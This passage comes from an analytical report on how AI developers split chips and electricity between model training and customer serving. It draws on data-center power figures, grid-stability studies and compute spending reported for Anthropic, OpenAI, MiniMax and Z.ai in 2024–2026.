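That result probably overstates what a frontier company could gain. The tests used at most 64 serving chips and models of up to 32 billion weights. The estimate that serving used only 19% of the chips' arithmetic capacity came from replaying a day of requests to a small model on eight chips. A company that is already limiting its customers' usage has much less spare capacity during the day.

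*DeltaServe* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It slows fine-tuning when customers are sending many requests, so research done this way gets the least compute when demand is highest. In a heavy-load test on four chips, DeltaServe met its response-time target for every request, while a rival system that kept training met it for 83%.

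A company can also generate attempts on rented chips. *RLBoost* (2025) uses cheap ones that the owner can take back at any time. When too few are available, the training chips sit idle waiting for attempts, so the system has to generate some on the training cluster.

### Older chips and mixed clusters

Another way to reduce the conflict is to train on the newest chips and serve on older ones, roughly as OpenAI does. The largest example is Colossus 1, the data center that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. It has roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok*. The article draws on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which argues that this mix made the site poor for training because the fast chips sat idle until the slow ones finished.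 The site reportedly used only 11% of its theoretical computing power, while Meta and Google typically use 40% or more.

Mixing generations can't explain most of that gap. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, and a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so the site adds up to about 251,000 H100-equivalents. If every chip ran at the speed of an H100, the site would still deliver 220,000, or 88% of its capacity. That would bring a typical 40% down to about 35%. Software, networking or lack of use must account for the rest. "Couldn't be used" is therefore too strong, especially since the company could have trained on the 150,000 H100s alone, and the Mirae Asset report itself says that the company moved its core training from Colossus 1 to a newer site, Colossus 2.

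The site did suit serving, where each group of chips can work at its own pace. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), SpaceXAI said Anthropic planned to use the site to improve capacity for Claude's paying subscribers, and Anthropic expected access to all of it "within the month". That is much slower than loading a model onto chips the company already controls, but much faster than building a data center.

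For the same rated speed, an H100 uses about 75% more power than the newer GB200, counting each chip's share of the server. Where electricity is scarce, a company that keeps its H100s running for customers may have no power left for the chips it wants to train on.

### Chips that only run models

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom only for inference. Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin line, can handle both training and inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 on three open models. At the lower figure, 67 megawatts of Jalapeños could replace 100 megawatts of GB300s, which would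 free 33 megawatts and all the Nvidia chips. This calculation uses the chips' rated power and excludes power used by the rest of the data center.

OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026, too late to help much with that year's shortage. Each new family of models also needs its own low-level software. OpenAI's engineers, with help from AI, took up to two months to get three open models running well.

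The larger drawback is that the choice is hard to reverse. If customers leave, a company can use its idle Nvidia chips for pretraining, but Jalapeño isn't designed for training. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others for training. OpenAI could in principle still use idle Jalapeños for reinforcement learning, since generating attempts is inference. Google faces a milder form of the same risk. It had to guess the balance between training and serving several years before its two new chips reached the market.

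### Training across several sites

If a pretraining run could use chips in many places at once, a company could add any free serving capacity. But it is difficult to keep the copies of the model at different sites in agreement. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines an extreme case, a model with 72 trillion weights trained at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each site processes its part of a batch in about five seconds. All the sites then exchange their proposed adjustments to the model, ideally within a quarter of a second, so that a 100-day run takes at most five days longer.

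The difficulty in linking the sites is the volume of data, not the distance, since a signal covers the whole route in 24 milliseconds. Neighboring sites need a connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Permits could be harder to get than the money, and each added link is another place where a run can fail. Nvidia has already tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

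Google DeepMind's method, Decoupled DiLoCo, needs far less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model and sends it to a central program one piece at a time. The program combines the pieces from whichever sites are ready and sends back the result. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84 in a simulation with eight data centers. With real chips, the team trained a model with 12 billion weights in four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The method can also mix chip generations. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

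Sites can drop out and rejoin without stopping the run, so a serving site could in theory join every night and leave in the morning. But each site needs enough free chips to train a complete copy of the model, which is easy for a model with 12 billion weights and much harder for one with a trillion. The experiments used only thousands of real chips, and the results for millions come from simulation. If the method works as well for frontier models, serving and pretraining will compete for many more of the same chips.

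The times in this table are rough judgments for a company that already controls the chips.

| Chips now used for | Possible new use | How soon | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining run | Serving customers | Within hours | The run pauses or slows down |
| Serving, on general-purpose chips | Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Within hours | Customers can need the chips back within seconds, and every step brings new weights to send |
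| Serving, on general-purpose chips | Fine-tuning and small experiments | Within hours | Mostly limited to nights and quiet periods |
| Serving, at scattered sites | One large pretraining run | Within months or longer | Needs new fiber, or a low-bandwidth method that works for frontier models |
| Serving, on inference-only chips | Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Within months for a new family of models, then within hours | Each family needs its own low-level software |
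| Serving, on inference-only chips | Pretraining | Not at all | The chips aren't designed for it |

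## How training and serving compete for electricity

A chip that can switch between training and serving needs power for either job. A finished data center's electrical and cooling equipment can support only a limited number of megawatts, which the company divides among racks doing different work. Before a data center is built, its developer competes with other projects for a grid connection, turbines, transformers and permits. A company can reallocate a site's power within hours, but getting power for a new site usually takes years.

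### Dividing 2 gigawatts

Suppose a company has 2 GW for its computers and wants to use 1 GW for a training run that should take 100 days. Serving needs 1.3 GW during the 12 busiest hours of the day and 0.8 GW during the other 12. The company owns enough chips, so electricity is its only limit. During the busiest hours it needs 2.3 GW, which is 0.3 GW more than it has. During the other 12 it needs 1.8 GW and has 0.2 GW left over.

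Over 12 hours, the daytime shortfall is 3.6 GWh and the spare energy at night is 2.4 GWh, so moving work into the night can make up at most two thirds of the shortfall. The remaining 1.2 GWh is 5% of what the run needs each day. A run that could shrink to 0.7 GW by day and grow to 1.2 GW at night would therefore finish in about 105 days. The table compares this with less flexible arrangements, assuming training speed is proportional to power.

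| Arrangement | Run's power by day | Run's power at night | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run keeps 1 GW and the company limits customers | 1.0 GW | 1.0 GW | 100 days |
| The run shrinks by day and grows at night | 0.7 GW | 1.2 GW | 105 days |
| The run shrinks by day but can't exceed its planned size | 0.7 GW | 1.0 GW | 118 days |
| The run stays at a size that always fits | 0.7 GW | 0.7 GW | 143 days |
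| The run pauses by day | none | 1.0 GW | 200 days |

A synchronized run can't easily use the power that becomes available when customer demand falls, because engineers normally have to stop and restart the run to add or remove chips. The spare power may also be at a different site. If serving is spread over 20 data centers, each has about 10 MW left at night, and a rack in one can't use the spare power in another. Experiments and reinforcement learning attempts can use that power where it is. Batteries at the training site could also help. About 3 GWh of storage, charged at night, would let the run draw a steady 0.95 GW and finish in 105 days, ignoring losses.

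The company would probably choose something close to the first row and use the spare power at night for experiments. In busy hours, customers would then get 1 GW of the 1.3 GW they want, so the company would have to delay or turn away nearly a quarter of their use.

A site has to be able to supply its peak draw, which is well above the average. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) model a server with eight H100s that draws 7.3 kilowatts on average and 8.5 at most, so about 14% of the power reserved for it goes unused. Racks used for serving peak at different moments, so a company can risk installing a few more than the site could supply if they all peaked at once. Training racks peak together, which makes that much riskier. Cooling also uses some of the site's power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,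 2026* (2026) assumes that a site's total draw at peak is 1.2 to 1.4 times what its computers use. If the 2 GW in the example had to cover the whole site, the computers would get 1.4 to 1.7 GW.

### Steady by the hour, unsteady by the second

A large training run draws roughly the same power every hour for months, but its power swings constantly within each hour because the chips draw much less when they pause calculating to combine their results. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume that these pauses come about once a second and cut power by 30% on average. A 1 GW run would then drop by 300 MW and recover about every second. They took these values from published measurements of smaller systems because no measurements from the newest sites were public. Newkirk and colleagues point out that individual servers can also change their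 draw by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and all the servers in a run tend to do so together.

Serving has nearly the opposite pattern. Its power demand rises and falls by hundreds of megawatts over a day as people wake up and go to bed, but it is smooth from one second to the next because thousands of unrelated requests average out. Grid operators have relied on this averaging, called load diversity, for a century. In *From Barrier to Bridge*, Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) argue that training undermines load diversity, because a single job can make a city-sized load rise or fall all at once.

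Bashir and colleagues' main example is an event in Northern Virginia in July 2024, when about 1.5 GW of data center load dropped off the grid within seconds. A transmission line fault triggered it, so it is better evidence of the danger of concentrating data centers in one area than of the danger of training. The researchers also expect that spreading the same chips over hundreds of sites would let fluctuations in power demand average out again. That would work if the sites did unrelated jobs, but a single training run spread over several sites would presumably pause at all of them at once. In Ko and Zhu's simulations, dispersed sites could make oscillations across the grid worse.

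These simulations leave out serving, on the assumption that it runs on separate, low-power equipment. But many of the largest sites run several kinds of work side by side, which makes the swings smaller relative to the site's total draw. Batteries and other equipment can absorb much of the remaining swings. The swings are therefore more likely to add cost and engineering reviews to a training site than to prevent it from being built.

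Serving can go wherever a few megawatts are free, while a large training run needs hundreds of megawatts at one point on the grid, or at a few well-connected ones. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that SambaNova, a chip company, sells air-cooled inference racks for buildings that telecom and hosting companies already have, because new data centers take too long to build. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, says new capacity is appearing in states that had little before, such as Ohio, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Louisiana. It takes this as a sign that developers now give more weight to power and land, particularly for large training centers.

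A grid operator must also check that lines and power plants can handle the new load on the worst day of the year. Bashir and colleagues calculate that a 10 GW campus would equal 11.7% of peak demand on Texas's main grid. Training has an advantage over serving here because a company can pause a training run for a few hours without losing customers. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the US grid could have 76 GW of spare capacity if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all at times of peak demand, which is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. A developer might get a connection sooner by agreeing to such cuts, but Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

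### The wait for power and what it costs

US data centers' electricity use rose from 76 TWh in 2018 (1.9% of the national total) to more than 200 TWh in 2025 (4.8%), according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) projects a share of 9% to 17% by 2030, depending on how many planned projects are finished. The International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024 (cited by Bashir and colleagues). All of these totals include ordinary data centers as well as AI ones. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI data centers alone had a capacity of about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025.

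Electricity supply is growing more slowly than demand. Newkirk and colleagues report waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some US regions and four to seven years for a new gas turbine. Even when a data center can connect, there may not be enough power plants to supply it. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 GW, mostly because of data centers. Crosier and colleagues note that PJM's July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about 525 MW of new supply.

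Newkirk and colleagues value each hour that a chip can't run at $2.40, the rental price of an H100. At that rate, a year's delay for 100,000 chips costs $2.1 billion. The chips and their servers use about 800 GWh a year, so paying 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour would add $160 million a year. A developer could pay that premium for 13 years before it added up to the cost of a one-year delay.

In one model, solar panels with batteries take two years to build, a gas plant takes about four, and a grid connection takes between two and a half and five, depending on the state. Solar power with batteries rarely provides the cheapest electricity, but it is the cheapest choice in 85% of US locations when the cost includes computing time lost while waiting for power. If a gas plant takes three years instead of four, the share falls to 55%.

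The model probably gets some of these waits wrong. For grid connections, it uses how long power plants waited to join the grid between 2018 and 2023, because no equivalent record existed for data centers. Gas power can also come online much faster than the model assumes. Ostrovsky notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days with gas turbines, although the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls.

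The $2.40 figure is also too high for some companies and too low for others. It is based on chips sitting idle until the site opens. If a developer can install them elsewhere, or hasn't been able to buy them yet, the delay costs much less. But if the site was meant for frontier training, Newkirk and colleagues expect the lost time to be worth substantially more than the rental price.

### The power needs of a single training run

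Ko and Zhu repeat a striking projection, that one frontier training run could draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. It comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI. That report starts from about 100 MW in early 2025 and calculates how fast a run's power grows each year as

growth in training compute / (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

EPRI assumes that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, runs get 10% to 20% longer, and hardware gets 33% to 52% more efficient. Power therefore grows each year by a factor of between 4.2/(1.2 × 1.52), or 2.3, and 4.2/(1.1 × 1.33), or 2.9. After also allowing for uncertainty about compute, EPRI estimates a factor of 2.2 to 2.9, with a central value of 2.6. That gives 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. EPRI adds that growth at the higher end is less likely to be achievable, a caveat that Ko and Zhu leave out.

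The power a training run needs depends heavily on how long it lasts. Runs used to get 25% to 50% longer each year, and EPRI's forecast is higher than the historical trend mainly because it expects this growth to slow. A company short of power could let its runs keep getting longer. A run that needs 8 GW for 200 days could use 4 GW for 400, but the model would arrive more than six months later. EPRI cites an earlier estimate that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it.

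Ostrovsky gives a newer figure, 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. This figure also comes from Epoch AI, and EPRI's central growth rate leads to about the same number, so it isn't much of an independent check. Ostrovsky also says the power needed has roughly doubled every year. Doubling every year from 100 MW in early 2025 would give only about 3 GW by early 2030 and 6 GW by the end of that year.

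At EPRI's growth rates, the largest training run should have reached about 330 to 490 MW by August 2026. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* reports that the largest run in Epoch AI's database at that time drew only a little over 100 MW. But a bigger run could easily be missing from the database, because developers disclose less about their runs than they used to and models appear months after their training began.

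Data centers are a better guide to what is possible. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November 2026 the largest was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW for its computers. The largest one planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW by May 2028, which would mean a doubling time of about 17 months. The slowdown may be partly an artifact, because the list includes only sites where construction has started. Even at the slower pace, the largest site would reach about 5 GW in early 2030. A 4 GW training run would fit but would use most of the site's power, and a 10 GW run would need several sites.

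Training runs of this size would leave a developer little power for serving customers. EPRI expects US AI data centers to reach about 50 GW by 2030. A developer with a fifth of that would have 10 GW, so a 4 GW run would use 40% of its power and an 8 GW run 80%. Any run in the upper half of EPRI's range would need more power than the developer had. If US capacity instead reached 100 GW, as Ostrovsky projects, those shares would halve. The high estimates for a single run therefore make sense only if total capacity also grows very quickly, or if a company is willing to turn away most of its customers for months.

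### Power or chips in 2026

Either electricity or chips can be the tighter limit. Within a year, there were reports of chips sitting in a warehouse because no site could power them, and of finished buildings that had power but no chips.

In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because "I don't have warm shells to plug into", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling (quoted in *What if we run out of capacity*). By spring 2026, the shortage had shifted to chips. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said there were not enough to fill the data centers under construction, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* also describes data center power as the earlier constraint and the supply of logic and memory chips as the current one. Both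 accounts come from the same firm, so they count as one piece of evidence, but spending figures are consistent with them. The five largest cloud companies had tripled their yearly investment since 2024, while their hardware suppliers had raised theirs by only 50%.

Reports of power shortages returned in autumn. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026), citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that Amazon was expecting about $3 billion worth of Nvidia racks a month and storing some in warehouses until sites had power. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because GPU capacity it was renting from other companies would arrive late. Microsoft's finance chief didn't give a cause for the delay, but Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* suggests electricity shortages and local opposition as possible reasons.

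The clearest case is in New Mexico, where regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply Oracle's Project Jupiter. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle then issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially if the project is late or fails. SemiAnalysis now expects an Oracle site without a gas pipeline, apparently Project Jupiter, to open in 2029. Epoch AI's November list still shows OpenAI's New Mexico site, probably the same project, reaching 1,750 MW in 2028.

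National counts of delayed projects are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* cites at least 47 large US projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of planned projects are credible. Other widely reported figures showed only 5 of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 under construction, but SemiAnalysis rejects this comparison because it believes the 12 GW figure is wrong by a multiple. Many announced projects never had a customer or a power supply, so their failure doesn't reduce the capacity available for training or serving.

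The leading AI developers quickly got more power in 2026 at their largest sites, which were already in use. In January and early February, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 in Memphis and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had a combined 1,076 MW for their computers, according to Epoch AI's estimates. By November they had about 2,800 MW.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in northern China had about 150 MW in February 2026, roughly a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now, but its size doesn't show whether chips or electricity limited it. *AI Data Centers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that in Australia, the data center operator NEXTDC removed contracts worth about A$140 million from its 2027 forecast when a power line to one of its sites stalled.

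For the leading US companies, chips were probably the tighter limit in the spring, and by autumn power was tighter at some sites. When chips are scarce, moving a chip to serve customers leaves one fewer for research, regardless of where the chip is. A company short of power can still serve customers from many small sites, but it can't easily combine those sites for a 1 GW training run. A late power connection at one very large site can therefore delay a training run even when the company has plenty of power in total.

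## How much compute goes to customers: company accounts and outside estimates

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. The best information comes mainly from the share prospectuses of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese companies (MiniMax and Z.ai), and from OpenAI financial documents that reached journalists. These sources give the division in dollars.

| Company and period | Research side | Serving side | Serving share | Basis |
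|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | press reports, adjusted by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% | Epoch AI's reading of reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | press reports of late-2025 projections |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | at most 44% | prospectus, partly estimated |
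| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | at most 27% | prospectus, partly estimated |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | prospectus |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | prospectus |

The research figures cover all R&D compute, which for Anthropic includes internal use. The percentages in the two half-year rows are shares of all compute, though neither column includes free access to Claude.

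The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 depends on an accounting assumption. The company reportedly spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, and recorded another $1 billion for research compute whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion, and counted it with training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training. Inference's share would be 31% if OpenAI didn't spread the cost at all, and 23% if it spread it over three years. The documents behind these figures date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They presumably also leave out Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI thinks cost less than OpenAI spent on inference. Even if Microsoft's use had cost as much, inference would have made up only 42% of the combined total.

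A year later, Epoch AI puts the split between research and serving at roughly even. Applied to OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, that gives about $8 billion for each. On that estimate, research spending rose by about 60% in a year while spending on serving more than quadrupled, and serving accounted for about two thirds of the increase. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, provide a loose check on the total. They show costs of $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. The payments to Microsoft are close to the reported cloud bill, although some of the money may have paid for other things, and the headline figures don't separate research from serving.

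Leaks of this kind about Anthropic have been fairly accurate. From reports in late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the company would spend $6.8 billion on compute that year and earn $4.5 billion. The prospectus later gave figures of $7.3 billion and $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog thezvi.

Even the total compute available to Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab is uncertain, because Epoch AI has to guess how much of each parent company's compute goes to the lab rather than to cloud customers and other work.

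### Anthropic's first half of 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on October 26 and amended a week later. Tom's Hardware used it to break down the company's compute bill, combining Anthropic's figures with its own estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | filed |
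| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | filed |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | estimated |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | estimated |

The last line is the first minus the second and third. Serving's share is 2.38 divided by 8.95, or 27%. This is a ceiling, presumably because cost of revenue can include things other than compute.

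The estimate for free access is also an upper limit, and probably well above the actual cost. For 2025 it is $119 million, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives $120 million for all of Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships in the same six months. Tom's Hardware therefore seems to have treated nearly the whole category as possible free use. The research side's share of the 2026 total was probably between 66%, if free access cost the full $640 million, and 73%, or $6.57 billion, if it cost nothing.

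Serving's share seems to have fallen gradually, from 44% before the second half of 2025 to about 34% during it and 27% after. The 34% comes from subtracting the filed figures for early 2025 from the full-year figures, which leaves about $1.7 billion for serving out of about $5 billion. This estimate is rough because it mixes a leaked number with filed ones.

Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.863 billion, more than its bill for the entire first half of the year. Revenue was 1.72 times that amount, but Sacra's *Anthropic* warns against treating this ratio as a profit margin on serving customers, because the bill also covers research.

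### Customers waited while research grew

In the simplest account of crowding out, a surge in customer demand takes chips away from research. Anthropic had such a surge, with revenue up 14-fold in a year, and was also short of chips. The company wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". That line also appears in the amended filing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

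Anthropic spent $6.6 billion more on compute in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and most of the increase went to research. Research spending on compute grew about fivefold, rising by at least $4.7 billion, while serving paying customers took at most $1.4 billion of the increase, or about a fifth. At OpenAI in 2025, serving users took about two thirds of the increase in compute spending.

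Part of the explanation is that serving became much cheaper. Anthropic earned 14 times the revenue for 2.3 times the serving cost, so it didn't need many more chips to sell far more output. Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage also held serving costs down, since a company can't spend money running models on chips it doesn't have. But Anthropic did have more chips, which it was using for research. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has software that routes work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company assigns capacity wherever it is most productive. Some research chips were surely unsuitable for serving or too slow to reassign, but Anthropic must have largely chosen how to divide its chips between research and serving.

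The choice implies that Anthropic puts a high value on research. Each dollar it spent on serving brought in $6.80, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. If another dollar of serving would have earned as much, a company following the equal-value rule would keep that dollar in research only if it was worth more than $5 there. The real threshold was probably lower, because extra use by flat-fee subscribers may have earned nothing, and subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Selling more to other customers might have required lower prices.

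Even so, research compute might have grown faster with fewer customers. If Anthropic had had the same $8.95 billion of compute in early 2026 but spent no more on paying customers than a year before, the research side would have had $7.29 billion and grown sixfold instead of fivefold. If Anthropic had served nobody, paying or free, research could have had all $8.95 billion. Customers therefore used at most about a third of the compute that research could have had. If progress follows the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, losing a third of that compute would slow progress by about 19%.

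That is an upper limit, since Anthropic would have had less compute without its customers. The difference may be modest over so short a period, though, because the company had ordered much of this capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, when its revenue was tiny and investors were paying for its growth.

Half-year totals could hide a shorter squeeze on research. The most likely time for one was the first quarter of 2026, when revenue was 2.3 times that of the previous quarter but compute spending rose only about 16%, from $2.9 billion to $3.4 billion. Even then, research compute probably didn't shrink over the quarter as a whole. Revenue was far higher in the second quarter than in the first, so the first quarter presumably accounted for less than half of the $2.38 billion spent on serving in the half-year, or under $1.2 billion. In the last quarter of 2025, serving probably cost at least $0.84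 billion, half of the $1.7 billion estimated above. On these estimates, spending on serving rose by at most $0.35 billion, less than the $0.47 billion increase in total compute spending. A jump in free use could have used up the difference, though, and research could still have lost chips for a few weeks.

### How much of research is the final run

Companies can move chips from experiments to customers without delaying the model already in training, and experiments and similar work take most of the research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

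The two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the operations needed to train each published model and converted them to money:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 25% utilisation, meaning the chips reach a quarter of that speed, and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁴ operations on H800s takes 1.12 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

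MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Its training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and the median of $18 million is about 40% of the company's total for final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. That figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The spending estimates also appear inconsistent. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI's comparison of company spending gives $142 million for just the last three of those quarters.

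All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

Even so, companies could cut experiments a lot before having to cut final training runs. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, or 7% of its compute spending. It could have halved its research budget and still paid for all of them. If final runs also took 10% of Anthropic's research compute in early 2026, other research had about $5.3 billion. Anthropic could have used that money to more than triple its spending on paying customers without taking chips from final runs. The 10% share may not hold for Anthropic, however, because it comes from OpenAI in 2024 and reinforcement learning has grown since then.

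A yearly average also understates the share of compute a final training run uses while it is under way. GPT-4.5 probably trained from about May to September 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end estimates, it had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in the middle of the year, so the run would have used between a fifth and a half of the fleet. During those months, a surge of customers would have used up the spare experimental capacity much sooner than the yearly average suggests.

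Cutting experiments leaves the next model less well prepared, which should hurt the leading companies most. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can copy what has worked elsewhere and spend more of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to test the idea. If they are right, companies behind the frontier have fewer experiments to cut when customers need more compute, but also lose less by cutting them.

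### Staff as a third group of users

AI companies' own staff also compete with customers for inference compute. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

At $2 an hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day. But list prices are well above the cost of the chips. If OpenAI's cost is 15% of the list price, as Anthropic's appears to be, a researcher's daily use occupies about 7.5 H100s. Every thousand researchers would need between 7,500 and 50,000 H100s, or 0.4% to 3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of its fleet now. The heaviest users could raise the average well above the median, and other staff use the models too. Still, day-to-day use on this scale seems to take only a small share of OpenAI's compute.

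When customers are waiting, the list price is the better measure of what this use costs OpenAI, because a customer would have paid roughly that much for the same output. A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day for 250 working days a year uses output that OpenAI could have sold for $600,000. OpenAI presumably thinks the faster research is worth the lost sales.

The $5.93 billion on the research side includes Anthropic's internal use, so the fivefold growth in research could have come mainly from staff using Claude more. But if internal use was negligible in early 2025, it would have had to reach about $3.1 billion in the first half of 2026 for the rest of the research side to have grown no faster than serving. That is more than Anthropic spent on serving all its paying customers.

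Internal use also makes it harder to say what counts as research. When an Anthropic engineer uses Claude to fix a bug in the Claude app, the work benefits customers directly, but the compute is probably counted as research and development. The published figures don't separate this kind of use from using Claude to produce training data for the next model.

### From dollars to chip-hours

A dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which the amended filing describes as costing "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour, the full $9.9 billion bill bought only as much compute as $7.4 billion would at long-term prices. If the second quarter's bill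 also included no short-term capacity, compute grew by about 33% between the quarters, while spending grew by 78%.

Price differences also affect estimates of the split between customers and research. OpenAI uses cheaper equipment for serving customers, and Anthropic may do the same. If Anthropic's serving chips cost 30% less for the same computing power, the 27% of spending that goes to serving corresponds to about 34% of the compute. If Anthropic counts expensive short-term capacity as a serving cost, the 27% figure would instead overstate serving's share of compute.

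The 27% may also leave out some of the compute used to serve customers who buy Claude through cloud marketplaces. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's platforms brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the three companies keep a fee. Hindustan Times reports that partner fees rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Anthropic records these fees under sales and marketing, so if they cover any of the chips that run Claude for those customers, serving uses more compute than the 27% suggests.

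Anthropic also has to decide how to account for a chip that serves customers by day and trains models at night, or one that sits idle while engineers test a new cluster. According to Tom's Hardware, the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split among training, research and serving. Counting all idle time as research, for example, would overstate research's share.

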